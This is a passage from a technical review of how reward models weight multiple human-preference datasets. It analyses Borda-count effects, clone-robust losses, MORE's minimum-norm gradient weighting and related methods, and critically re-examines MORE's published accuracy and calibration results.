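The combined model falls between the other two on both measures, as expected of a compromise. Because of the relabelling, this comparison tests what happens when standards conflict, not how often they do. MORE's datasets have distinctive prompts, so they are probably closer to the original HH-RLHF. Fixed weights can still matter for such datasets because capacity and training are limited. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, trained for only one epoch.

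### Weights need a target

Dataset size and the number of datasets have little to do with the reward model's purpose. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead use a small, trusted target set to represent that purpose, and learn a weight for every training pair. A dataset weight is the special case in which all pairs from one dataset share a weight. The method calculates how the loss on the target set would have changed if a pair had counted slightly more during training, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats. They then train the final model with the weights fixed.

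The researchers applied this to 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, with 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and coding as the target. Loss on held-out pairs of the same kind fell from 0.6631 without weights to 0.5572 with them. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these subjects from unweighted training. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion.

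Driss and colleagues compared training on all the target pairs with reserving some to set the weights. At every budget they tested, held-out loss was lowest when they reserved 250 target pairs for setting the weights and trained on the rest.

This is good evidence that weights can matter a lot when there is a standard to aim at. Here, qualified annotators or programs that check answers supplied the target labels. No such set of labels exists for contested values, and choosing the target pairs means choosing whose judgements count.

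### Ranking many answers

So far the example has had one pair of answers. With more answers to the same prompt, the reward model has to fit all the pairs with one score per answer, which can give surprising results.

Suppose that each answer can have any score, that the developer draws pairs at random from the available answers, and that labels are unlimited. Setting the slope of the loss with respect to the score of answer y to zero gives

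$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r_y - r_z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where z is a randomly drawn answer and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer y to z. The right-hand side is y's average win rate. The left-hand side increases with $r_y$ and is the same function for every answer, so the answer with the higher average win rate always gets the higher score. Ranking candidates by average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo; Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for labels that depend on something the model cannot see, such as who the annotator is. Dataset weights do not change the rule. If all groups judge the same pairs equally often, the weights just replace each win rate with a weighted average of the groups'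 rates.

The Borda count need not agree with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z:

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Average win rate against the other two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

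The 60% who love X also prefer Y to Z. X has the highest average utility and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. Y still gets the highest score because it beats Z by 90% to 10%, while X beats Z by only 60% to 40%.

The fitted scores (solved from the equation above, with Z set to zero) also show that calibration to the mixture can fail. They imply that 46% of people prefer X to Y, but 60% do. A single score per answer can match every answer's average win rate without matching the rate for each pair. More data would not fix this, because a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several, as Shirali and colleagues prove.

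Whether Y is the wrong answer is debatable. If a "shared preference" means one that most people hold, there is a decent case for Y, because 90% prefer it to Z. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and critics usually complain that it rewards blandness. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot stops mentioning grants for low-income students because most of its users are richer and would rather read something else. They also warn that a system that gave full weight to the strongest preferences could end up serving extremists. The two rankings do agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with mild conditions on its shape.

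Part of the difficulty is that labels carry little information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, a majority with a mild preference outvoted the one person in ten who found an answer offensive. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that such a minority can lose no matter how strongly it objects.

Their remedy replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks each pair correctly. If utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, the new loss recovers the ranking by average utility. In simulations with AI personas based on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help the offended minority, because utilities in that example are far from symmetrical and most labels still favour the offensive answer. The model also loses calibration, because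 the new loss ignores the size of the margins.

In real reward models, one set of parameters also determines all the scores. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a linear reward model trained on complete preferences can misrank two answers even when every annotator agrees on their order. This can happen because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get that pair wrong. So pooled training does not guarantee that a reward model will learn even a unanimous preference.

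### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda ranking also depends on which answers the developer samples. In the example above, Y ranks first only if Z makes up more than a quarter of the sampled answers. With one copy of each answer, Z's share is a third. Adding two paraphrases of X lowers it to a fifth, so X ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed. Adding two paraphrases of Y instead would also put X first.

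Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated political groups' preferences from 1,519 questions and calculated Borda rankings of the possible replies. Changing how often each reply appeared as an alternative could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top reply for 136. This dependence on sampling does not come from having too little data, although the study tested survey replies rather than chatbot answers.

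Language models make near-duplicates easily, since many samples may express the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is not robust to them: adding an answer arbitrarily close to an existing one can change the scores substantially. They propose weighting the answers themselves. Each answer is a point in a space S of possible answers, and its weight w(y) is the fraction of S that lies closer to y than to any other sampled answer. The new loss is

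$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r_y-r_z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r_y^2,$$

where λ here sets the strength of a penalty on large scores and is not a dataset weight.

Procaccia and colleagues give an example with answers at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9,1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The change gets smaller as the copy gets closer to the original. The researchers also proved that the fitted scores are stable if people give similar answers similar rewards.

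The researchers tested the standard loss and the weighted loss on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the scores hardly changed. The researchers built this case to show the problem and say it does not indicate how common the problem is.

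The weights stop the number of paraphrases from affecting the ranking, but unlike dataset weights, they don't affect whose preferences count. They also depend on how the developer represents answers as points and measures distance. In the example with X, Y and Z, the winner would depend on whether Z's region takes up more than a quarter of the space, which is almost as arbitrary as counting copies. The theory also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, but a newly generated answer usually appears in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers into clusters so that each cluster has enough comparisons.

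## Computing adaptive weights from the gradients

MORE recomputes the dataset weights for every batch from the gradients of the per-dataset losses, rather than keeping them fixed throughout training. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each model parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If two datasets' gradients point in roughly the same direction, one step can lower both losses, but if they point in opposite directions, any step that lowers one loss raises the other.

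### One training step

In the procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 80 preference pairs, 16 from each of the five datasets.
2. Run the model on both answers in every pair and keep its final internal state for each answer.
3. For each dataset i, compute $g_i$, the gradient of the per-dataset loss with respect to the reward head only.
4. Find the dataset weights that make the weighted sum of the five gradients as short as possible.
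5. Multiply each per-dataset loss by its weight, add up the results, and update the whole model on the total.

The fourth step is minimum-norm weighting:

$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i = 1.$$

With 40,000 pairs from each dataset, one pass through the data takes 2,500 steps and produces 2,500 sets of weights.

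Zeng and colleagues use only the reward head's gradient to save computation. A gradient over all of LLaMa2-7B has about seven billion entries per dataset, while the reward head has 4,096. Because the head is linear, its gradient also has a simple form:

$$g_i = -\frac{1}{16}\sum_{b=1}^{16} (1-p_b)\,\big(z_{c,b}-z_{r,b}\big),$$

where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the internal states for the chosen and rejected answers and $p_b$ is the probability the model gave to the label. Two datasets therefore "agree" if chosen answers differ from rejected ones in the same direction in the model's internal space. This is not quite agreement between people. The annotators of a summary dataset and a chat dataset could have identical values and still produce almost perpendicular gradients, because what makes a summary better may look nothing like what makes a chat reply better.

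### Why the shortest combination lowers every loss

The rule comes from *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012), which shows how to find a direction that lowers several functions at once. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapts it to neural networks that learn several tasks.

Call the shortest combination $d$. All the combinations allowed by the constraints on λ form a shape with the gradients at its corners (a line segment for two datasets, a triangle for three), and $d$ is the point of that shape closest to the origin. Moving from $d$ a little way towards any corner $g_i$ cannot bring it closer to the origin, so $d\cdot(g_i-d)\ge 0$, or

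$$g_i\cdot d \;\ge\; \|d\|^2 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A small step of size η against $d$ changes loss i by about $-\eta\, g_i\cdot d$, so every loss falls by at least $\eta\|d\|^2$ unless $d$ is zero. The weighted average of the $g_i\cdot d$ is exactly $\|d\|^2$, so $g_i\cdot d = \|d\|^2$ for every dataset with positive weight, and the losses on those datasets fall at the same rate. Losses on datasets with zero weight may fall faster.

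If $d$ is zero, no direction lowers every loss to first order, and the point is called Pareto stationary. Every Pareto optimum (a point where one loss can fall only if another rises) is Pareto stationary, but so are some worse points.

For two datasets the solution has a closed form:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1-\lambda_1,$$

with $\lambda_1$ set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number and to 1 if it gives more than 1.

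Take $g_1=(1,2)$ and $g_2=(1,-1)$, which agree on the first coordinate and conflict on the second. The formula gives $\lambda_1 = 3/9 = 1/3$ and $\lambda_2=2/3$. The combined gradient is (1, 0), so the conflicting components cancel and both losses fall by η. Equal weights would give (1, 0.5), which lowers the first loss by 2η and the second by 0.5η. The total reduction is larger with equal weights in this case, but minimum-norm weighting lowers both losses by the same amount.

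With more than two datasets, Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and MORE does the same. It begins by computing every inner product $g_i\cdot g_j$, a 5 × 5 table for five datasets, and after that never needs the gradients themselves. The weights start out equal. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

1. Find the dataset t whose gradient has the smallest inner product with the current combination $d$. This is the dataset that the current direction helps least.
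2. Use the closed form to find the shortest point on the line between $d$ and $g_t$, and call the share of $g_t$ at that point γ.
3. Multiply all the weights by 1 − γ and add γ to the weight of dataset t.

The algorithm stops when γ is close to zero or after a set number of rounds. In the example, the starting combination is (1, 0.5), whose inner products with the two gradients are 2 and 0.5. The algorithm picks the second dataset, finds γ = 1/3, and reaches weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in one round.

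### Where the rule does not favour shared preferences

The example above is a favourable one. The table compares it with three others.

| Dataset gradients | Minimum-norm weights | Combined gradient | Gradient with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (1, −1) | 1/3, 2/3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| (3, 0) and (0.5, 0) | 0, 1 | (0.5, 0) | (1.75, 0) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.8, 0.2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.5, 1) |
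| (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1/2 shared by the first two, 1/2 | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0) |

In the second row, the two datasets' gradients point in the same direction, yet the shorter one gets all the weight. In general, this happens when the cosine of the angle between two gradients is at least the shorter length divided by the longer. If one gradient is twice as long as the other, the shorter one gets all the weight at any angle up to 60 degrees. The weights therefore collapse because the gradients have similar directions but unequal lengths.

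A dataset's gradient can be small because the model already fits the dataset, in which case the rule puts more weight on pairs from which the model has little left to learn. It can also be small because the labels are close to random and their effects cancel, at least in a large batch. Neither is a reason to think that the dataset represents shared preferences.

The effect of the short update depends on the optimiser. Zeng and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so shortening all updates by the same factor would change little. The weights still matter because they apply to the whole model. In the second row, for example, no part of the model learns from the first dataset in that step.

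When gradients are perpendicular, as in the third row, the squared length of the combination is $\sum_i\lambda_i^2\|g_i\|^2$, which is smallest when each weight is proportional to $1/\|g_i\|^2$. A gradient twice as long as another therefore gets a quarter of its weight. The weights again reflect the gradients' lengths, since perpendicular gradients neither agree nor conflict.

In the last row, the gradients of two datasets point in one direction and the gradient of a third points in the opposite direction. The combined gradient is zero, so the third dataset blocks learning. It would do so even against ten datasets, because extra copies of a gradient don't change the shape whose closest point the rule looks for. This rule counts a preference as "shared" only if all the datasets share it, so training a reward model on what most groups prefer requires a different rule.

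Minimum-norm weights have the advantage that, unlike equal weights, they would not change if someone listed a dataset twice. This protection weakens when the copies' gradients come from separate batches, because noise makes the gradients differ.

### Does the rule shrink only the drift?

Zeng and colleagues justify MORE by splitting the reward into a shared part and a drift specific to each dataset. In their derivation the weights leave the gradient of the shared part alone and minimise the gradient of the drift. There is something to this. Suppose each dataset's gradient is $g_i = s + d_i$, where $s$ is common to all of them. Because the weights sum to one, $s$ passes into the combined gradient unchanged, whatever the weights are. But the rule they implement minimises the length of the whole gradient:

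$$\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2 = \|s\|^2 + 2\,s\cdot\sum_i\lambda_i d_i + \Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i d_i\Big\|^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the weights, and the last is the drift. If every drift is perpendicular to the shared part $s$, the middle term is zero and the justification holds. Otherwise, the rule can also shorten the total by giving more weight to drifts that point against $s$.

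The two aims can lead to very different weights, as the gradients (3, 0) and (0.5, 0) show. Let $s$ be their average, (1.75, 0), so that the drifts are (1.25, 0) and (−1.25, 0). Minimising only the drift gives equal weights and a combined drift of zero. The implemented rule puts all the weight on the second dataset and leaves a drift of (−1.25, 0), the largest magnitude possible under this split.

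The deeper problem is that the average was an arbitrary choice of $s$. Any vector can serve as $s$, with each dataset's drift defined as the remainder. With $s=(3,0)$, the first dataset has no drift and should get all the weight, whereas with $s=(0.5,0)$, the second should. We cannot tell from the preference data which split is right. The implemented rule in effect sets $s$ to zero, so everything the model learns counts as drift.

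The derivation has two other gaps. First, a shared reward function does not produce a shared gradient, because each dataset has its own prompts and answers. Changing the weights therefore changes how much the model learns about the shared reward on summaries compared with chat. Second, the derivation splits the loss on the total reward into a loss on the shared part plus a loss on the drift, but the Bradley–Terry loss can't be split this way. If the shared part and the drift each contribute a margin of 1, the gradient of the actual loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.12, whereas a loss on the shared part alone would give 0.27.

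In an earlier version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues argued that extremely diverse datasets make it more likely that some set of weights cancels the drift exactly. This is plausible for a single pair, where cancellation only requires drifts of both signs. But the 80 pairs in a batch share one set of weights. Because the five weights must sum to one, only four can be chosen freely, while the head's gradient has 4,096 entries to cancel. Adding a dataset can never lengthen the shortest combination of gradients, since its weight can be zero, but a shorter gradient is not evidence that the lost part was drift. For example, the shortest combination of five perpendicular gradients of equal length is 45% as long as each of them, and equal weights produce it.

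MORE works best when the datasets differ only by noise. Suppose every batch gradient is the same $s$ plus independent noise spread over thousands of dimensions. The noise vectors will be nearly perpendicular to each other and to $s$, so the middle term almost disappears, and each weight is inversely proportional to the squared length of the noise. Statisticians use this weighting to average measurements of unequal precision, and it gives the most accurate estimate of $s$. The rule then recovers what the datasets share, but there are no conflicting preferences to resolve.

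### The final layer and small batches

The guarantee that every loss falls applies only to the parameters whose gradients go into the calculation, which in MORE are the head's. Suppose the head's gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −1), as before, and that one parameter elsewhere in the model has a gradient of 6 for the first dataset and −1 for the second. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, that parameter's combined gradient is 4/3. The step lowers the second dataset's loss by η through the head but raises it by 4η/3 through the other parameter, so the loss rises overall. Likewise, a veto in the head doesn't stop learning in the other layers.

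Sener and Koltun also avoid computing full gradients. They take the gradient of each loss with respect to the internal states that the shared layers produce, which requires only one backward pass, and prove that minimising the length of the weighted sum of these gradients still leads to a Pareto optimum under certain assumptions. Their networks have a separate output layer for each task, so their proof does not cover MORE, which uses the gradient of a single head shared by all datasets.

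A gradient computed from sixteen pairs is also noisy. Suppose two datasets have one-dimensional gradients that both average 0.5, but in any one batch each gradient is independently either 1.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. In half of the batches the signs differ and the combined gradient is zero. Averaged over all batches, the combined gradient is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for equal weights, because the veto responds to disagreement that is only sampling noise. Exact cancellation is much rarer in 4,096 dimensions, but the weights still depend on which pairs are in the batch. *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* proves that a stochastic version of the method converges in the long run, but that may not help much in a run of 2,500 steps.

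MORE's published code may soften some of these problems. The training command in its documentation, dunzeng (2024), in *MORE (Multi-objective Reward Modeling)*, includes two settings that are missing from the paper's formula. One is "l2" normalisation. If this means dividing each gradient by its length before solving for the weights, then (3, 0) and (0.5, 0) both become (1, 0), and neither has an advantage. With two datasets, the weights would then always be one half each, because the shortest combination of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint. With five datasets, the weights would depend only on the angles between the gradients. If the code then applies these weights to the original losses, the update is no longer guaranteed to reduce every loss, even for the head. Normalisation would not remove the veto, because (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) already have equal lengths.

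The other setting is a momentum of 0.99, described in the documentation as stabilising optimisation. If each step keeps 99% of the previous value, this averages over roughly the last 100 batches, or 1,600 pairs per dataset, which would remove much of the noise.

That smoothing may be essential. The command puts one pair from each dataset on each of eight processors and accumulates two rounds before updating, which gives the paper's 16 pairs per dataset. Unless the code combines gradients across processors and rounds before it solves for the weights, it computes each set of weights from only one pair per dataset. Anyone reusing the code should first check whether it combines them.

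### Related rules in policy training

Researchers have also used minimum-norm weighting to train the language model itself on several objectives, and had the same problem with gradient lengths. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning to be both helpful and harmless, with one reward model for each. They object that minimum-norm weighting improves all objectives at the same rate, even when one is nearly finished and another has far to go, and that the objective with the smallest gradient dominates the update.

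GAPO divides each gradient by the p-th power of its length before finding the shortest combination. Each objective with positive weight then improves in proportion to the p-th power of its original gradient's length, so objectives with more room to improve do so faster. Like MORE, GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients to save memory.

| Method | Helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpful (HH-RLHF) | Harmless (HH-RLHF) |
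|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm weighting | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

These are scores from the reward models used in training, so part of the gain could come from over-optimising those models. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of the starting model, and GAPO with p = 1 did well on both objectives. With two objectives and p = 1, however, the minimum-norm calculation gives each rescaled gradient a weight of one half, because the two have equal lengths. GAPO's advantage over plain minimum-norm weighting in this setting therefore comes from the rescaling alone.

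A variant of GAPO lets the user choose fixed weights for the rescaled gradients. It mostly gave better trade-offs than fixed weights on the rewards when the two weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse results when they were 0.2 and 0.8.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, have a different complaint about minimum-norm weighting, which is that it can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, including ones far from the trade-off the user wants. Their method, RACO, does without a reward model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with one loss per objective. The user sets weights $w_i$, and the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$ is the starting point for each update. RACO then looks for a mixture of the gradients that the weighted update serves badly and adds a correction towards it:

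$$p = \arg\min_{p}\Big\{G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|\Big\}, \qquad G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i,$$

$$\text{update direction} = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G=\sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i.$$

The $p_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, and the constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the correction to a fraction of the length of $g_0$. Taking the smaller of $p_i$ and $w_i$ keeps a low-priority objective from dominating the correction. For example, if the user's weights are $w=(0.8, 0.2)$ and $p=(0.4, 0.6)$, the smaller values are $(0.4, 0.2)$, so the first objective has the larger share.

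This lets a dissenting objective slow the update but not veto it. For the gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal user weights, $g_0$ is (0.33, 0). With c at 0.4, the correction points towards the dissenting objective and reduces the update to (0.2, 0), which still follows the majority but is 60% as large. Because the correction is always shorter than $g_0$, it can never cancel it.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. The better summary was longer in 60% of pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved both objectives, while the methods based on weighted losses improved quality but worsened brevity. Without clipping, the correction heavily favoured the low-priority objective, and clipping helped most when the user's weights were unequal. Results on safety data were more mixed, with GPT-5.1, used as the judge,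 rating RACO's answers above the baselines' in most settings but not all. The best value of c varied between models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so it needs tuning.

They also prove that any point to which RACO converges is a stationary point of the ordinary loss with the user's fixed weights, so training with those weights could in theory have ended at the same point. RACO's advantage must therefore come from the path it takes during training, which of several stationary points it reaches, or stopping before convergence.

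### Would well-chosen fixed weights do as well?

Sener and Koltun argued that a weighted sum of losses makes sense only when tasks do not compete, and reported that their method beat every baseline on three image benchmarks. Two groups challenged this kind of result in 2022. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*) retested minimum-norm weighting and several other adaptive methods on the same image benchmarks and on simulated robot tasks. They compared these methods with the plain sum of the losses, using standard precautions against overfitting such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping. No adaptive method consistently beat this baseline. On 50 robot tasks, the baseline took about 15 hours, while minimum-norm weighting took more than a week.

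They attribute part of the benefit of adaptive methods to less thorough training. Minimum-norm weighting can stop wherever two gradients point in opposite directions, even if the total loss could still fall a long way. Late in training on 40 face-recognition attributes, the gradient of the summed loss was larger under this rule than under the baseline, which shows that the rule had minimised the total loss less fully. Less thorough training reduces overfitting, but other techniques do so with less computation.

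This matters for MORE in particular because a reward model trained less thoroughly would have smaller margins, and so be less overconfident, even if the weights did not favour shared preferences. Early stopping or temperature scaling might then reduce calibration error as much as MORE does.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared adaptive methods with a range of fixed weights instead of a single baseline. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once, with French getting between 10% and 90% of the training examples. Every adaptive method ended up on the same trade-off curve as the fixed weights, and in most runs the adaptive weights barely changed. When the second language was Romanian, with 610,000 training examples to French's 41 million, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best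 test results for both languages. The adaptive methods settled near equal weights and did clearly worse.

Xin and colleagues also suggest why the original papers reported such favourable results. Choosing the learning rate from a sparse grid of three values produced six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so a new method with a slightly better-tuned learning rate can easily look like an improvement.

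Their results have some theoretical support. If all the losses are convex, each Pareto optimum can be reached with some set of fixed weights, so no adaptive method can do better than training to convergence with the right fixed weights. A reward model's loss is convex in the head's parameters when the rest of the network is frozen, but not when the whole model is trained, as in MORE.

Defenders of adaptive weights can reply that finding the right fixed weights takes many trials, but later work weakens this argument. With five datasets, and weights in steps of 0.1 and at least 0.1 each, there are 126 combinations to try. According to *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), the best fixed weights are fairly consistent across model depths and widths, so a developer can search with a small model. Driss and colleagues' learned weights also transferred from small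 models to larger ones. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) found that good fixed weights tend to coincide with certain gradient properties, such as similar sizes, and used these properties to choose weights without a full search.

Adaptive weights outscored fixed weights in at least one later test. *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two for Llama-3.2-1B, although the weights applied to distillation losses, which train a model to imitate another's outputs. When training sampled tasks in proportion to their data, the adaptive method averaged 25.03 on six benchmarks, while the best fixed weight scored 24.38. With more even sampling, the scores were almost identical, at 24.54 and 24.51. The adaptive method also needed tuning, because two of the four schedules for updating its weights scored 23.96 and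 23.64, below the best fixed weight.

The objection about speed hardly applies to MORE, because its gradients cover only the final layer and take very little computation. In the translation experiments, computing a full gradient for each task cut training from about 11.5 steps per second to 4.8, and a larger model was a better use of the extra computation. Kurin and colleagues also allow that the plain sum may do worse in some settings. Neither of the 2022 studies trained reward models or measured calibration, so their results do not rule out a benefit there.

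A more basic reply is that tuning the weights requires a target, and there is no agreed target when values are contested. Minimum-norm weighting also involves a choice about whose preferences count, though it may seem to avoid one, because it aims for equal progress on every dataset and lets any dataset block an update that would increase its loss.

The comparison in MORE's paper does not show whether adaptive weights are better than tuned fixed weights, which would be a harder test than the pooled baseline it used. The instructions in the code's documentation leave resampling on for that baseline, so its weights were roughly equal.

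### What to log

Most of these problems are easy to see if the developer records the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them. The inner products that the Frank–Wolfe algorithm already computes give both.

| Quantity | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Effective number of datasets, $1/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ | It stays near 1, so the weights have collapsed onto one dataset (with equal weights it would be 5) |
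| Length of each dataset's gradient | The shortest gradient nearly always gets the largest weight |
| Cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients | All are close to zero, so the weights mostly reflect lengths |
| Length of the combined gradient, divided by its length under equal weights | It is often close to zero, so opposed datasets are blocking learning in the head |
| Held-out loss for each dataset | One keeps rising while the others fall |
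| Average size of the margins for each dataset | They are much smaller than with fixed weights, so better calibration may just reflect less training |

Collapse can also occur under rules other than minimum-norm weighting. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes it in a rule that favours the task with the lowest reward and, unless restrained, puts all the weight on that task.

Three further checks need extra computation. The one that needs the least is to pause training and compute the weights on several different batches without updating the model. If the weights vary as much between batches as between datasets, they are mostly noise, and the batches should be larger or the weights smoothed.

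The developer can also average each dataset's weight over the training run and train a second model with those averages as fixed weights. If the second model is just as good, adapting the weights during training helped only by finding the averages.

The most informative check is to shuffle all the pairs into five random groups and run MORE on those. The random groups have the same mixture of preferences, so the weights have no differences between groups to correct. If calibration improves as much as it did with the real datasets, the improvement comes from something else, such as shorter updates.

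## What the experiments on adaptive weighting found

Almost all the direct evidence on MORE comes from Zeng and colleagues, who proposed it. They posted the first version of their paper in December 2023 and the last in October 2024, and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They used base models from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models.

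### Accuracy and calibration by model size

Zeng and colleagues trained reward models from Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMa2-7B and LLaMa2-13B (B means billion parameters). They sampled 40,000 pairs from each of the five datasets, trained for one epoch with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and cut inputs off at 512 tokens. They compared MORE with pooled training, with separate models for each dataset, and with the average of the separate models' scores. Each separate model's accuracy is for its own dataset only, so achieving that accuracy in practice would require knowing which dataset each new prompt resembled.

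Each cell gives average accuracy on the five test sets, followed by ECE.

| Base model | Separate models | Average score | Pooled training | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.51%, 0.0362 | 54.86%, 0.0543 | 62.38%, 0.0541 | 63.34%, 0.0364 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 66.13%, 0.0342 | 54.78%, 0.0685 | 64.00%, 0.0456 | 64.01%, 0.0366 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 69.27%, 0.0334 | 58.20%, 0.0391 | 70.13%, 0.0570 | 70.32%, 0.0458 |
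| LLaMa2-13B | 71.46%, 0.0275 | 53.42%, 0.0471 | 70.90%, 0.0561 | 70.32%, 0.0502 |

Some of these printed averages don't match the accuracies for the individual datasets. For example, the average for pooled training at 1.4B should be 62.64%, which cuts MORE's lead from 0.96 to 0.70 percentage points. At 13B, the separate models should average 70.87%, slightly below pooled training instead of above it.

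MORE had a lower ECE than pooled training at every size, but the advantage shrank from 33% at 1.4B to 20% at 2.8B and 7B, and 11% at 13B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a larger model handles mixed preferences better. That explains little of the narrowing between 7B and 13B, where the ECE of pooled training fell by only 0.0009 while MORE's rose by 0.0044. MORE's ECE rose with each increase in size, while the separate models' ECE fell. Each size was run only once, so this trend could be partly luck, but if it's real, the method helps least on the larger models that developers would prefer to use.

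Ranking reward models by ECE can be misleading, because a model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. At 7B, the average-score method had a lower ECE than MORE (0.0391 against 0.0458) but an accuracy of only 58%. At 13B, it again had the lower ECE, but its accuracy was barely better than guessing.

### Gains and losses on each dataset

The next table shows MORE's accuracy minus that of pooled training, in percentage points. The last column is the standard error of a single accuracy at 7B, calculated from the number of test pairs.

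| Test set | 1.4B | 2.8B | 7B | 13B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −0.93 | −1.10 | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 0.00 | −0.39 | 0.00 | −0.69 | 0.9 |
| OASST1 | +2.30 | +0.21 | +1.26 | −0.41 | 1.5 |
| WebGPT | −2.59 | +0.91 | −1.68 | −2.47 | 1.5 |
| Summarize | +4.73 | +0.44 | +1.55 | +0.55 | 1.0 |

With a 7B model, MORE lowered accuracy on WebGPT from 71.95% to 70.27%, which is 15 more mistakes in 901 pairs. It raised accuracy on Summarize from 69.30% to 70.85% and on OASST1 from 64.62% to 65.88%. MORE never beat pooled training on Helpful or Harmless, the two datasets it was supposed to help most.

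Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Both models rank the same test pairs, so the standard error of the difference in their accuracy depends on how often exactly one of them is right, which Zeng and colleagues don't report. If this happens on 10% of pairs, the standard error is about 1.05 points on WebGPT and about 0.4 points for average accuracy. MORE's lead of 0.19 points at 7B is then half a standard error, and its deficit at 13B is about one and a half. Only the gain on Summarize at 1.4B would be clearly statistically significant even if the two models' mistakes were independent.

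These standard errors reflect only the choice of test pairs. Accuracy would also vary somewhat with the random seed used in training, but the paper reports no repeated runs, so the size of that variation is unknown. It is fair to conclude that MORE and pooled training were about equally accurate, so the case for MORE depends on its calibration.

### A larger gain in an early version

An early version of the paper reported a stronger accuracy result. For that version, Zeng and colleagues trained only Pythia-1.4B, with a learning rate 50 times higher than in the final experiments. MORE's average accuracy was 62.35%, compared with 60.09% for pooled training. Most of the gain came from Harmless, where MORE scored 61.85% and pooled training 52.63%.

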